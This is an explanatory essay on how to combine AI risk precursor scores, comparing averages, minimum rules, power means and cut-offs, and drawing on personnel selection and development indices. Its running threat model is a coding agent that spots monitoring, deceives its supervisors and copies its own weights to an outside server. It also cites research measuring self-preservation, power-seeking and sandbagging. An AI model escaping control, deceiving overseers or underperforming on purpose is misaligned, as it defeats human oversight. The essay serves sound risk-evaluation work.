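# Weakest Component or Average: Combining AI Risk Precursor Scores

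## What does it mean to combine precursor scores?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and outside evaluators test the model for abilities and tendencies that could contribute to serious harm. They may measure whether the model can tell a test from real use, whether it deceives its supervisors, and how long it can work without help. A precursor is an ability or tendency that a harmful scenario would require, or that evaluators expect to see before the harm itself. A model's scores on several precursors make up its profile. An aggregation rule is a rule for deciding what the whole profile implies.

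Evaluators use precursors because they cannot safely wait for the harm. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a loss of human control over an AI system may be irreversible by the time anyone can observe it directly. They also point out that most research examines warning signs one at a time, which leaves open what combination would indicate real danger.

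A single test is not enough, because most serious scenarios require several precursors at once and a high score on one is a poor predictor of the others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. The aggregation rule matters because of this unevenness. If the model with the higher score on one test also had the higher score on every other test, any sensible rule would rank the models in the same order.

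### Ability, propensity and the threat model

Some precursors measure what a model can do (abilities), and others measure how readily it does it (propensities). For example, a model might be able to write a very convincing lie but almost never write one.

Evaluators measure abilities and propensities differently. To measure an ability, they try to bring out the model's best performance with good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts, which is called elicitation. To measure a propensity, they put the model in situations where it could show the behaviour and count how often it does so without being pushed. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean that the model solved 60 per cent of the tasks under elicitation or that it misbehaved in 60 per cent of the situations.

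The framework of Huang and colleagues includes both abilities and propensities. It divides loss of control into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, and measures 13 aspects of these with 29 tasks. The motive aspects, such as self-preservation and power-seeking, are propensities. The capability aspects are abilities: autonomous work, cyberattack, and work relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Monitoring evasion is a mixture, since recognising one's situation is an ability while sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is a propensity. Ability and propensity can also increase together. Huang and colleagues compared versions of the Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, and found that reasoning both improved capability and strengthened misaligned motives.

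Which precursors belong in a profile depends on the threat model, a stated account of how harm would come about, including what the AI system would have to do. Suppose that a company employs a model as a programming agent, and the feared outcome is that the model copies its own weights (the numerical parameters that make it up) to a server that the company does not control. To succeed it would need three abilities:

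- situational awareness, to recognise when monitoring is active;
- deception, to give its supervisors a false account of its work;
- autonomous action, to carry out a long series of technical steps unaided.

The threat model assumes that all three precursors are necessary. It also assumes that the AI model would try, so the combined score leaves out propensity for now.

### Compensatory, conjunctive and disjunctive rules

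Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three scores, each between 0 and 1, with higher numbers more worrying.

Under a compensatory rule, a higher score on one component can offset a lower score on another. The ordinary average is the familiar case:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3

In a simple average, a gain of 0.1 on one component cancels a loss of 0.1 on any other. In a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, the weights determine how large a gain on one component is needed to cancel a loss on another.

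A conjunctive rule requires every component to reach its own cut-off:

x₁ ≥ c₁ and x₂ ≥ c₂ and x₃ ≥ c₃

Its counterpart as a number is the minimum, min(x₁, x₂, x₃). However far deception exceeds its cut-off, the surplus does nothing for autonomous action.

A disjunctive rule replaces "and" with "or", so one sufficiently high component is enough to satisfy it. The corresponding numerical score is the maximum of the component scores. This rule suits precursors that could each lead to harm alone. For example, a model that can give real help with building a biological weapon is a concern whether or not it can also deceive its supervisors.

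*Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) describes a rule that accepts an option if it meets at least t of m criteria. Setting t = 1 gives the disjunctive rule and t = m the conjunctive one. Values in between give intermediate rules, such as "at least two of three". Under these rules, meeting one criterion can make up for missing another, but how far an option exceeds or misses a criterion doesn't matter.

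Huang and colleagues take another middle course and multiply their three factor scores together. Doubling one factor makes up for halving another, so strengths do offset weaknesses, yet a factor of zero brings the whole product to zero. Within each factor they average the aspects, unless a concrete scenario picks out particular ones. Their index is therefore fully compensatory inside a factor and much less so across factors. (A family of averages called power means covers the ground between the plain average and the minimum by degrees.)

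### Scores and verdicts

Some of these rules produce a composite index, a single number computed from several component scores, which lets evaluators rank models or track one over time. Others produce a verdict, a yes or no on whether a model calls for action. To turn an index into a verdict, someone must add a cut-off.

personnelSelectionUtility's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a manual for hiring analysts, describes the two main ways to reach a verdict, which are to set one cut-off on the composite or a separate cut-off on each measure. A conjunctive rule can produce either a verdict or a ranking. RAND's *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, which compares methods on a weapon-selection problem, lists the two versions separately as "satisficing" and "maximin". Satisficing gives a verdict by accepting any option that meets every minimum standard,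 while maximin ranks options by the score of their weakest attribute, from highest to lowest.

When all components share one cut-off, such as 0.5, the two forms agree, because every score reaches the cut-off exactly when the lowest score does. With different cut-offs, they can disagree. Suppose the threat model requires 0.8 on situational awareness, 0.5 on deception and 0.3 on autonomous action, and a model scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The model passes on autonomous action, its lowest score, but falls 0.2 short on situational awareness, its highest. "Weakest" therefore has to mean the required component that falls furthest short of its cut-off, called the limiting component, which here is situational awareness.

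A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false clearance is a verdict that a model is safe when it meets the conditions for harm, and a false alarm is a verdict that a model is dangerous when it does not meet them.

### Two models, opposite verdicts

Take two fictional models with the following profiles.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Deception | 0.9 | 0.6 |
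| Autonomous action | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Flagged if the mean is at least 0.62 | yes | no |
| Flagged if every score is at least 0.5 | no | yes |
| Flagged if any score is at least 0.8 | yes | no |

Given the same test results, an evaluator who sets a cut-off of 0.62 on the mean flags only Model A, while one who requires 0.5 on every component flags only Model B.

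Part of this disagreement comes from the particular cut-offs. Lowering the cut-off on the mean to 0.55 would catch both models. But changing the cut-offs cannot settle which model is more dangerous, because it doesn't change how each method ranks them. Any cut-off on the mean that is low enough to catch B also catches A, and any common cut-off on the components that is low enough to catch A also catches B.

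For the weight-copying threat model, the average can be misleading. Model A can spot the monitoring and lie about what it is doing, but it is poor at carrying out the copying. Its mean would still meet the 0.62 cut-off even if its score for autonomous action fell to 0.06. If all three abilities are necessary, and 0.5 on each is enough, then the average produces a false alarm about A and a false clearance of B. Neither assumption about the threat can be confirmed from the scores.

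The scores are also not probabilities. A 0.6 on a deception test might mean that the model succeeded in 60 per cent of the test cases, which is not the same as a 60 per cent chance of deceiving a real supervisor. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 by 0.2 therefore does not give the chance that Model A would succeed. Calculating that would require a real probability for each step and an account of how the steps depend on one another. Even the claim that A is weakest at autonomous action assumes that the three tests are comparable. On an easier autonomy test, A might have scored 0.7 and so passed the 0.5 cut-off on every component.

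Real data can produce the same split. Kohli and Jedidi fitted two models to cell measurements from 569 patients with breast lumps: a logistic regression, which is compensatory, and a counting rule that called a lump malignant when at least two of seven criteria were met. Both fitted about equally well. They then considered a sample with low values on two important measurements and high values on the rest. The regression put the probability of malignancy at 0.0016, while Kohli and Jedidi report more than 0.61 for the counting rule. (They reach 0.61 by adding two entries from their table; their formula gives about 0.54, which is still far above the regression's figure.) No patient in the data had such a profile, so there was no way to tell from the data which answer was right. Good overall fit is therefore weak evidence for a rule when the data contain no uneven cases.

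### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction is much older than AI testing. Kohli and Jedidi credit Johnson's *Some Neglected Principles in Aptitude-Testing* (1935) with first drawing attention to conjunctive and disjunctive rules, and pilot selection soon made the issue practical. In *A Method for Selecting Combinations of Tests and Determining Best "Cut-off Points"*, Lazarsfeld and Franzen (1943) studied trainees at the Pensacola naval air station and asked whether high psychomotor scores tend to offset failure on an intelligence test. They suspected that the better candidates have many compensating traits and the weakest probably have none. They also represented each candidate's scores on three tests as a point in a cube. Cut-offs select a rectangular block of the cube, whereas a weighted sum divides it with a slanted plane.

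The weighted sum was the standard tool at the time. Thorndike (1950), in *The Problem of Classification of Personnel*, called the multiple regression equation, which chooses the weights that best predict success in a job, the cornerstone of personnel selection. A weighted sum still works well where no single ability is indispensable. In the simulation by personnelSelectionUtility, an employer hires a fifth of 500 applicants. Hiring on an average of four measures gave an expected job performance 0.586 standard deviations above the mean. A staged procedure, which interviewed only those who passed a cheaper first round, gave 0.570 at about a third of the testing cost. However, the simulation assumes that performance rises steadily with every measure, which strongly favors averaging.

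Decision researchers adopted the same rules to describe how people make judgments. In 1970 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn showed that mathematical approximations of the conjunctive and disjunctive rules fitted certain decisions better than a weighted sum did. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, illustrates the conjunctive rule with an applicant for pilot training whose intelligence cannot make up for poor eyesight. Einhorn's approximation of this rule adds up weighted logarithms of the scores, which is equivalent to raising each score to a power and multiplying the results. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of product, with every power equal to one.

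The evidence that people judge this way was mixed. Ogilvie reports that in Einhorn's own studies, the conjunctive model described students' choices among jobs better than the linear model did, but the two models did equally well for graduate admissions. Ogilvie's experiments with ratings of job applicants generally favoured the linear model. These findings are about how people combine information, so they don't settle how people should combine it.

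Einhorn expected people to use conjunctive rules, which require passing every cut-off, when a wrong acceptance would have serious consequences. This makes sense in hiring, where each extra requirement makes a bad hire less likely. But when evaluators apply the same rule to dangerous abilities, passing every cut-off gets a model flagged. Each extra requirement then makes a flag harder to trigger, which reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that a dangerous model is cleared. An evaluator who wants the caution of the hiring rule would use a disjunctive rule for danger, which flags a model if any score reaches its limit and clears it only if every score stays below.

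## How much offsetting does each rule allow?

The arithmetic mean and the minimum are two settings of one formula, the power mean. Its exponent, p, controls how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. For three scores the formula is

M = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + x₃^p) / 3]^(1/p)

To use it, an evaluator raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root to get back to the original scale. Four settings cover most of what people use in practice:

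- p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean.
- p = 0 gives the geometric mean, which is the cube root of x₁ × x₂ × x₃. (The formula itself breaks down here because 1/p is undefined, but its results approach this value as p approaches 0.)
- p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃).
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

When the scores differ, lowering p lowers the result because the low scores count for more. Raising p above 1 makes the high scores count for more, and the result approaches the highest score as p grows without limit. If all the scores are equal, p makes no difference.

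*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) calls p the compensability exponent and uses it to re-score AI models. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted version, with a weight for each ability instead of equal thirds.

The table applies the four settings to the fictional Models A and B. The last column gives the highest result a model could reach with one score at 0.2 and perfect scores on the other two.

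| Rule | p | Model A (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | Model B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Ceiling with one score at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.733 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.415 | 0.600 | 0.429 |
| Minimum | towards −∞ | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |

Model A leads under the arithmetic mean and trails under the other three rules. The two models tie near p = 0.41, so the ranking reverses well before the rule approaches the minimum. Under the geometric mean, no model with a component score of 0.2 can match Model B. The same is true of the product that Huang and colleagues use to combine their three factors, because taking a cube root doesn't change the order of the models.

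### The rate of exchange between two scores

A more exact way to describe offsetting is to ask how much one score must rise to cancel a small fall in another. The power mean stays constant as long as the sum x₁^p + x₂^p + x₃^p does. A small change d in a score x changes its term in that sum by about p × x^(p−1) × d. Setting the loss on the weak score equal to the gain on the strong one, and cancelling p, gives

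rise in strong score ≈ (strong score / weak score)^(1−p) × fall in weak score

(The same result holds at p = 0, where the derivation uses logarithms.) Model A's strong scores are 4.5 times its weak one. For a fall of 0.01 in autonomous action, one of the strong scores therefore needs to rise by about:

- 0.01 at p = 1, since 4.5 to the power 0 is 1;
- 0.045 at p = 0;
- 0.20 at p = −1, since 4.5 squared is 20.25.

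At p = −1, one strong score would have to rise from 0.9 to 1.1, but the scale ends at 1. Even raising both strong scores to 1 would not quite make up for the loss. The harmonic mean allows offsetting in principle, but when a model's scores are this uneven, the strong ones cannot rise enough to achieve it.

Model B's scores are equal, so its rate is one for one at every p. The choice of p matters more the further apart the scores are. It also gives the lowest score the most influence on the index, whatever that score measures.

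Weights, which are set separately, change how much each component counts at every level, but they don't make a zero any harder to offset than it already is in the weighted sum. Prunty and colleagues use one parameter to control how sharply the weights favour the most important abilities and another, p, to control whether the abilities can substitute for one another.

The difference shows up in a debate about measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests models in ten cognitive domains and gives each a tenth of the total score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system scoring 90 per cent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage still earns 9 points out of 100 from those two domains, even though a system that cannot retain anything lacks something essential. He proposes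 weighting domains by how central they are to intelligence, but his illustrative weights, based partly on human test data, lower memory storage from 10 per cent to 7. Applied to the published scores of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that scored zero on memory storage, they raise its total from 57 to about 64. On their own, the weights therefore reduce the penalty for lacking memory storage, though Reynolds also proposes separate tests of whether abilities last over time, which might catch the problem.

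### What each rule needs from the scales

This arithmetic means little unless the scores support it. In a later paper, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first, commensurability, is whether differences on the component scores have a common meaning, so that adding them makes sense. The second, compensability, is whether offsetting is acceptable for the purpose at hand. Choosing p answers only the second question.

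Scores measured in the same unit should not always be allowed to offset each other. Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm that wants to use an AI system to draft memos on two kinds of employment question. After lawyers review the drafts, 1 memo in 200 still has a serious defect on the first kind and 18 in 200 on the second. The firm's tolerance is 3 per cent. Both figures are defect rates, so they can be averaged. But if nine requests in ten were of the first kind, the pooled rate would be about 1.4 per cent, and the firm would be approving a use with a defect rate of 9 per cent, three times its tolerance. Reynolds therefore keeps the two rates separate. He also treats any citation that leads nowhere as a red line that good work elsewhere cannot offset, and says that drawing such a line is a value judgement for the firm, which no amount of test evidence can settle.

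Putting every test on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make the scores comparable. Reynolds notes that a change of 0.10 in benchmark accuracy is not equivalent to a change of 0.10 in the probability of a defect. Equal weights don't fix this, because a component whose scores vary more has more influence on the result. If every model scores between 0.45 and 0.55 on deception while autonomy scores range from 0 to 1, an equally weighted average will rank the models largely by autonomy.

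The rules differ in what they require.

**The arithmetic mean needs common units.** A gain of 0.1 has to be worth the same on each test, or the weights have to correct for the difference. The mean doesn't need a meaningful zero, because adding 0.2 to every model's score on one of three tests raises every model's mean by 0.067 and doesn't change the ranking.

**The geometric mean needs a true zero.** Changing a test's units can alter the ranking under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean, because doubling every model's score on one test multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor. Moving the zero, however, can reverse the geometric mean's ranking. Suppose the autonomy test is multiple choice with five options, so guessing earns 0.2, and Models A and B have raw scores of 0.4 and 0.8. With the raw autonomy scores, the geometric mean puts A ahead, at 0.687 against 0.660.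 Subtracting the 0.2 for guessing gives the earlier scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and puts B ahead, at 0.600 against 0.545. Under the arithmetic mean, A leads by 0.067 either way.

**The minimum needs comparable levels.** It doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, but it is meaningful only if 0.5 on one test represents a higher level than 0.4 on another. Changing the scale of a single test can change which score is lowest. Suppose that evaluators measure autonomous action by the longest task a model can finish, with eight hours as the top of the scale, and that a model manages two hours. It scores 0.25 on a linear scale and 0.78 on a logarithmic scale that runs from one minute to eight hours and counts each doubling equally. Either scale would be defensible, but if the same model scores 0.6 on situational awareness and 0.5 on deception, autonomous action is its weakest ability on the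 linear scale and its strongest on the logarithmic one.

Separate cut-offs avoid much of this problem. If copying the weights takes four hours of unaided work under the threat model, a model that manages two hours falls short on both scales, because changing the scale converts the cut-off along with the score. A conjunctive verdict therefore requires only that each test put scores in the right order. Naming the limiting component is harder because the size of a shortfall depends on the scale. Here it is 0.25 on the linear scale and about 0.11 on the logarithmic one.

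Prunty and colleagues chose p = 0 partly on these grounds. They infer each system's ability from its results on test questions, which language models had graded for difficulty on a scale where each level is a constant multiple harder than the last. On such a scale, ratios are meaningful and taking the geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms. They treat levels as comparable within an ability, but do not assume that a high level of working memory is equivalent to the same level of understanding other minds. This makes their results harder to interpret as p falls and the mean approaches the lowest score.

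### Re-scoring GPT-5

Fourati took the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published and recombined them at different values of p. His results show how much the choice of p can matter for a real model and how fragile the combined score can be. The domains measure general ability rather than precursors of harm, but the arithmetic is the same.

GPT-5's scores are very uneven in the table published by Hendrycks and colleagues. It scores 10 out of 10 in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 in general knowledge, 7 in reasoning and 6 in auditory processing. It scores 4 each in working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, 3 in speed, and 0 in long-term memory storage.

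Fourati reports that GPT-5 scores 58 per cent under the arithmetic mean, 50 per cent at p = 0.5, 16 per cent under the geometric mean and zero under the harmonic mean. The published scores now add up to 57 rather than 58. He considers the harmonic mean too punishing and the arithmetic mean too generous. He prefers to take the average height of the curve as p runs from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4.

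The difficulty is the zero. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces it with a floor of 0.000001. The 16 per cent depends heavily on that number. Recalculating from the published domain scores on a scale of 0 to 1 gives the following:

| Floor that replaces the zero | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average over p from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
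| 0.000001 | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 39% | 36% |

With ten domains, each tenfold increase in the floor multiplies the geometric mean by about 1.26. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Fourati's main formula uses a scale of 0 to 100, on which the same floor would give about 10 per cent, so his 16 per cent must come from scores between 0 and 1.

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest detectable competence. But distinguishing a success rate of one in a million from one in a thousand would take at least thousands of attempts, far more than a hand-assessed battery like this one is likely to include. A floor of 0.01 seems at least as defensible, and it more than doubles the result. Without memory storage, the other nine domains have a geometric mean of 58 per cent and an arithmetic mean of 63. Almost all of the fall therefore comes from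 the memory storage score, and most of its size comes from the arbitrary choice of floor.

Under every floor in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is lower than its arithmetic mean, and an improvement in memory would raise the geometric mean far more. Fourati simulates a successor that scores 30 per cent on memory storage and is otherwise identical. On the published scores, that change would raise the arithmetic mean by 3 points, to 60 per cent, and the geometric mean from 15 to 54. No power mean could rank GPT-5 below GPT-4, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in all ten domains.

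Fourati offers some outside support for his measure, though I don't think it adds much. His measure gives GPT-5 24 per cent, which is closer than 58 per cent to the roughly 10 and 18 per cent that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. It gives GPT-4 7 per cent, close to the model's 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

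Two near-matches between percentages on unrelated tests are weak evidence. If the floor is set to 0.01, GPT-5's figure changes to 36 per cent and the match largely disappears.

The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues add up narrower skills to get each domain score, so a domain can score well even if some of its skills score zero. GPT-5 gets 70 per cent for reasoning despite scoring zero on adapting to unstated rules. Fourati finds that a weighted geometric mean of the same reasoning skills gives 19 per cent. On speed, GPT-5 has full marks for three of ten skills and zero for the other seven, which gives 30 per cent by addition and about 0.01 per cent by the geometric mean. Splitting an ability into more parts tends to produce more zeros, so a strict rule applied to a fine breakdown can give almost any model a score near zero.

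### A second test without zeros

Fourati's second test avoids the problem with the floor because no model scores zero on any benchmark. He applied the same method to 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, which compares that model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, images, video and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro comes first at every value of p between −1 and 1 and scores 67 per cent on his integrated measure.

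The order of the other models is less stable. On the published scores, GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 under the arithmetic mean, but loses by 39.7 to 42.3 under the geometric mean. This is the same reversal as with Models A and B, but in real data. It depends on one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2. Without it, GPT-5.1 leads under both rules. Whether the reversal is informative therefore depends on whether what the index is meant to measure requires reading a screen, and Fourati's 17 benchmarks are a general collection that isn't tied to a particular task.

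Averaging over a range of p doesn't remove the need to choose, either, because it replaces the choice of a single exponent with a choice of two endpoints. For Models A and B, averaging from −1 to 1 gives about 0.54 and 0.60, which puts B ahead. Averaging from 0 to 1 gives 0.61 and 0.60, which puts A ahead.

In other data, the exponent p has little effect on the rankings. Prunty and colleagues scored six AI systems for 18 kinds of work activity, such as problem solving and administration, and varied p widely. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise orderings stayed the same at every value of p, and most of the changes involved systems next to each other in the ranking with overlapping scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities. This is probably because the six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses but different overall levels. When one system is better than another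 at nearly everything, changing the rule rarely changes their order.

### The Human Development Index and penalties for imbalance

Social statisticians have argued over the same choice for longer. The best-known case is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes to compare countries. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three. The agency then switched to the geometric mean so that a high income could no longer fully make up for short lives or poor schooling.

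Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) that the index's new formula, a geometric mean, sharply reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries. If a country scores 0.5 for health and 0.1 for income, then under the old formula, an arithmetic mean, income must rise by 0.01 to offset a fall of 0.01 in health. Under the geometric mean it must rise by only 0.002, because income is the lower score and a gain in it counts five times as much as an equal gain in health. On the index's scales, economic growth of about 1.3 per cent could offset the loss of nearly eight months of life expectancy, compared with nearly 7 per cent under the old formula.

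Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, who had worked on the 2010 index, defended it by arguing that it measures people's capabilities and not their welfare, so critics should not read its trade-offs as prices. That is a fair reply to putting a dollar value on a year of life, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. The agency adopted the rule to limit offsetting, but it made one kind much easier, because limiting offsetting for the weakest component means relaxing it for the others. The same would happen with precursor scores if the autonomy test were simply harder than the rest. Every model would score low on it, and small changes in the autonomy score would outweigh large changes in the deception score.

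A more recent index, from Shin's *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026), adjusts the populations of 144 countries for health and skills, then adds a bonus for readiness to use AI. The bonus is a score for infrastructure and innovation multiplied by a score for regulation and ethics. A country scoring 0.9 and 0.2 gets a bonus of 18 per cent, while one scoring 0.55 on both gets about 30 per cent, although the scores have the same sum. The full index tracks national output somewhat better than the version without the bonus, but a better fit does not show that the two conditions depend on each other. When Shin tested directly for an interaction between them, the data did not support one, and he presents the multiplication as a planning rule, not a causal finding.

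Some statisticians keep the arithmetic mean and adjust it for imbalance instead. The Mazziotta–Pareto index, used to measure well-being, takes the mean of the standardised scores and subtracts a penalty that grows with their spread. The penalty is the standard deviation multiplied by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). When the index measures something bad, such as poverty, its users add the penalty, so that imbalance always worsens a country's score.

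That convention can give the penalty the wrong sign for dangerous abilities. If a threat requires every ability, an uneven model is less dangerous than its average implies, so the penalty should be subtracted. The convention suggests adding it because high scores are bad. Applied directly to Model A's scores, the penalty is 0.163. Subtracting it gives 0.50, below Model B's 0.60, and adding it gives 0.83.

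## When does a threat model justify judging by the weakest component?

Judging a model by its weakest component is justified when a harm requires several abilities, because a model that lacks any one of them cannot cause the harm, however strong its other abilities are. An average misses this because a missing ability only lowers the score, even though it prevents the harm entirely.

The logic is sound, but it depends on three premises:

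- Every component is necessary, so the harm cannot come about without it.
- Evaluators know what level of each component the harm requires.
- Each test really measures its component.

A mistake about any of these three premises can lead evaluators to clear a model wrongly. The model may manage without an ability they thought essential, need less of it than they assumed, or have more of it than the test detected. Even when all three premises hold, the argument supports less than it seems to, as basic probability theory shows.

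### Limits on the chance of success

Suppose each score for Models A and B were the probability of getting through one step in a single attempt to copy the weights. Let p₁, p₂, ..., pₖ be the probabilities for the k steps.

An attempt can succeed only if it gets through the hardest step, so the chance of overall success cannot exceed the smallest p. There is also a lower limit. An attempt fails if at least one step fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure, which is k − (p₁ + ... + pₖ). Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower limit, or zero if the result is negative:

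max(0, p₁ + ... + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ chance that every step succeeds ≤ min(p₁, ..., pₖ)

The chance that all the steps succeed depends on how the steps are related. If they are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another, it is the product of the separate chances.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chances at the three steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
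| Lowest possible chance of overall success | 0 | 0 |
| Chance if the steps are independent | 0.162 | 0.216 |
| Highest possible chance of overall success | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the three chances | 0.667 | 0.6 |

Model A's mean is more than three times its highest possible chance of success. When every step is necessary and the scores are probabilities, the chance of overall success cannot exceed the lowest score. The mean is never below the lowest score, so it cannot serve as an estimate of overall success.

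The minimum is the upper limit. It is the right answer only if every attempt that gets through the hardest step also gets through all the others, which might happen if one underlying ability determines success at every step. At the other extreme, Model B could have no chance of completing all three steps. In ten attempts, it might fail to notice the monitoring in attempts 1 to 4, fail to deceive anyone in attempts 5 to 8, and fail at the technical work in attempts 1, 2, 9 and 10. It would then succeed at each step six times out of ten, but every attempt would fail on at least one step.

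A low minimum is therefore good evidence that a model would fail, but a high minimum is weak evidence that it would succeed, and becomes weaker as the number of steps grows. A model with a 0.9 chance at each of ten independent steps has a minimum of 0.9 but an overall chance of only 0.35. A model that is certain to pass nine steps and has a 0.5 chance at the tenth has a minimum and an overall chance of 0.5, so ranking by the minimum wrongly places it below the first model.

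Evaluators can avoid assuming independence by estimating each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying those conditional chances gives the exact overall chance. SaferAI, which builds numerical models of AI risk, uses this approach for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers ask experts how likely attackers are to succeed with one tactic given that they succeeded with the previous one. They also condition the estimates on the AI model's benchmark results, which accounts for some of the remaining correlation, since a more capable model tends to help at several steps.

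### Why "all required" does not mean "take the minimum"

A threat model that requires every step is not enough to justify using the minimum, because the product also fits that model. Under the product, a doubled chance at one step makes up for a halved chance at another. Only the minimum and separate cut-offs rule out such trade-offs entirely.

Cut-offs are justified when success depends on ability in a nearly all-or-nothing way. Suppose that copying the weights takes four hours of unaided work, and that models that can sustain only two hours almost never finish, while models that can sustain six almost always do. If the other steps behave the same way, the overall chance of success is close to 1 for a model that reaches every required level and close to 0 for any other, so a conjunctive verdict matches the threat.

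If the chance of success rises gradually with ability, cut-offs can flag one model and miss another that is more likely to succeed. Suppose a task has three necessary steps, and evaluators flag a model only if its chance of passing each step is at least 0.5. They would not flag a model with chances of 0.49, 1 and 1, although it would succeed in 49 per cent of attempts. They would flag a model with a chance of 0.5 at every step, although it would succeed in only 12.5 per cent of attempts if the steps were independent. The case for cut-offs therefore depends both on whether every step is necessary and on how sharply the chance of success changes around the required level.

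### From a test score to a probability

Test scores are not step probabilities, partly because the chance of success in a real attempt also depends on the target's defences and on what the model or its user can access. To convert scores into probabilities, researchers need a calibration that estimates how likely success at a precisely defined step would be at each level of test performance. Ideally, they would then check those estimates against real outcomes.

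In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. They wanted to know how much an AI model would improve the group's chance of creating and deploying the malware.

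The researchers measured the model's ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team had needed to solve each one. They picked five exercises, with times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the group's chance of success if that were the hardest exercise the AI model could solve. The experts made their first estimates alone, then discussed and revised them. Professional forecasters had already put the chance without AI at 25 per cent. The experts put it at 30 to 35 per cent with the models available at the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that had mastered the benchmark.

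These figures are rough. Seven experts answered every question, the researchers excluded two people's responses because they had misread the question, and the remaining estimates varied widely. The experts had only 15 minutes for each exercise. They also assumed that the criminals could get full use of the model, so a complete calculation would have to include the probability of that too.

Even so, a very low score on this benchmark reduces the estimated danger but does not remove it. If a model solved none of the exercises, the criminals would still have about a 25 per cent chance of success, because they can write malware themselves. Going from no AI help to mastery of the benchmark multiplies that chance by between 1.6 and 2.6. A rule that treated a very low score as a barrier would therefore be wrong. The weakest-component argument is more plausible when the AI system acts alone and nobody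 can make up for its weaknesses.

Calibration can also change how models rank. Suppose Model A's score of 0.2 on autonomous action corresponds to a 0.5 chance of doing the technical work, Model B's score of 0.6 corresponds to a 0.7 chance, and the other scores need no adjustment. Model A's low score would then largely reflect the difficulty of the test. Under independence, Model A would have a 0.405 chance of success and Model B a 0.252 chance.

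SaferAI later extended the approach to whole scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the product of how often someone starts the sequence of events, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, and the harm that results. They build the sequence by working backwards from the harm, and they leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary. Under any conjunctive rule, counting a merely useful ability as a required one wrongly lowers the estimated risk of every model that lacks that ability.

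They also describe a difficulty with dividing a scenario into steps. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark. But each division commits the modeller to a particular way of causing the harm and leaves out others that an expert might have considered when judging the larger step. Experts may also imagine different methods at different steps, so that their combined estimates describe an attack no one could carry out.

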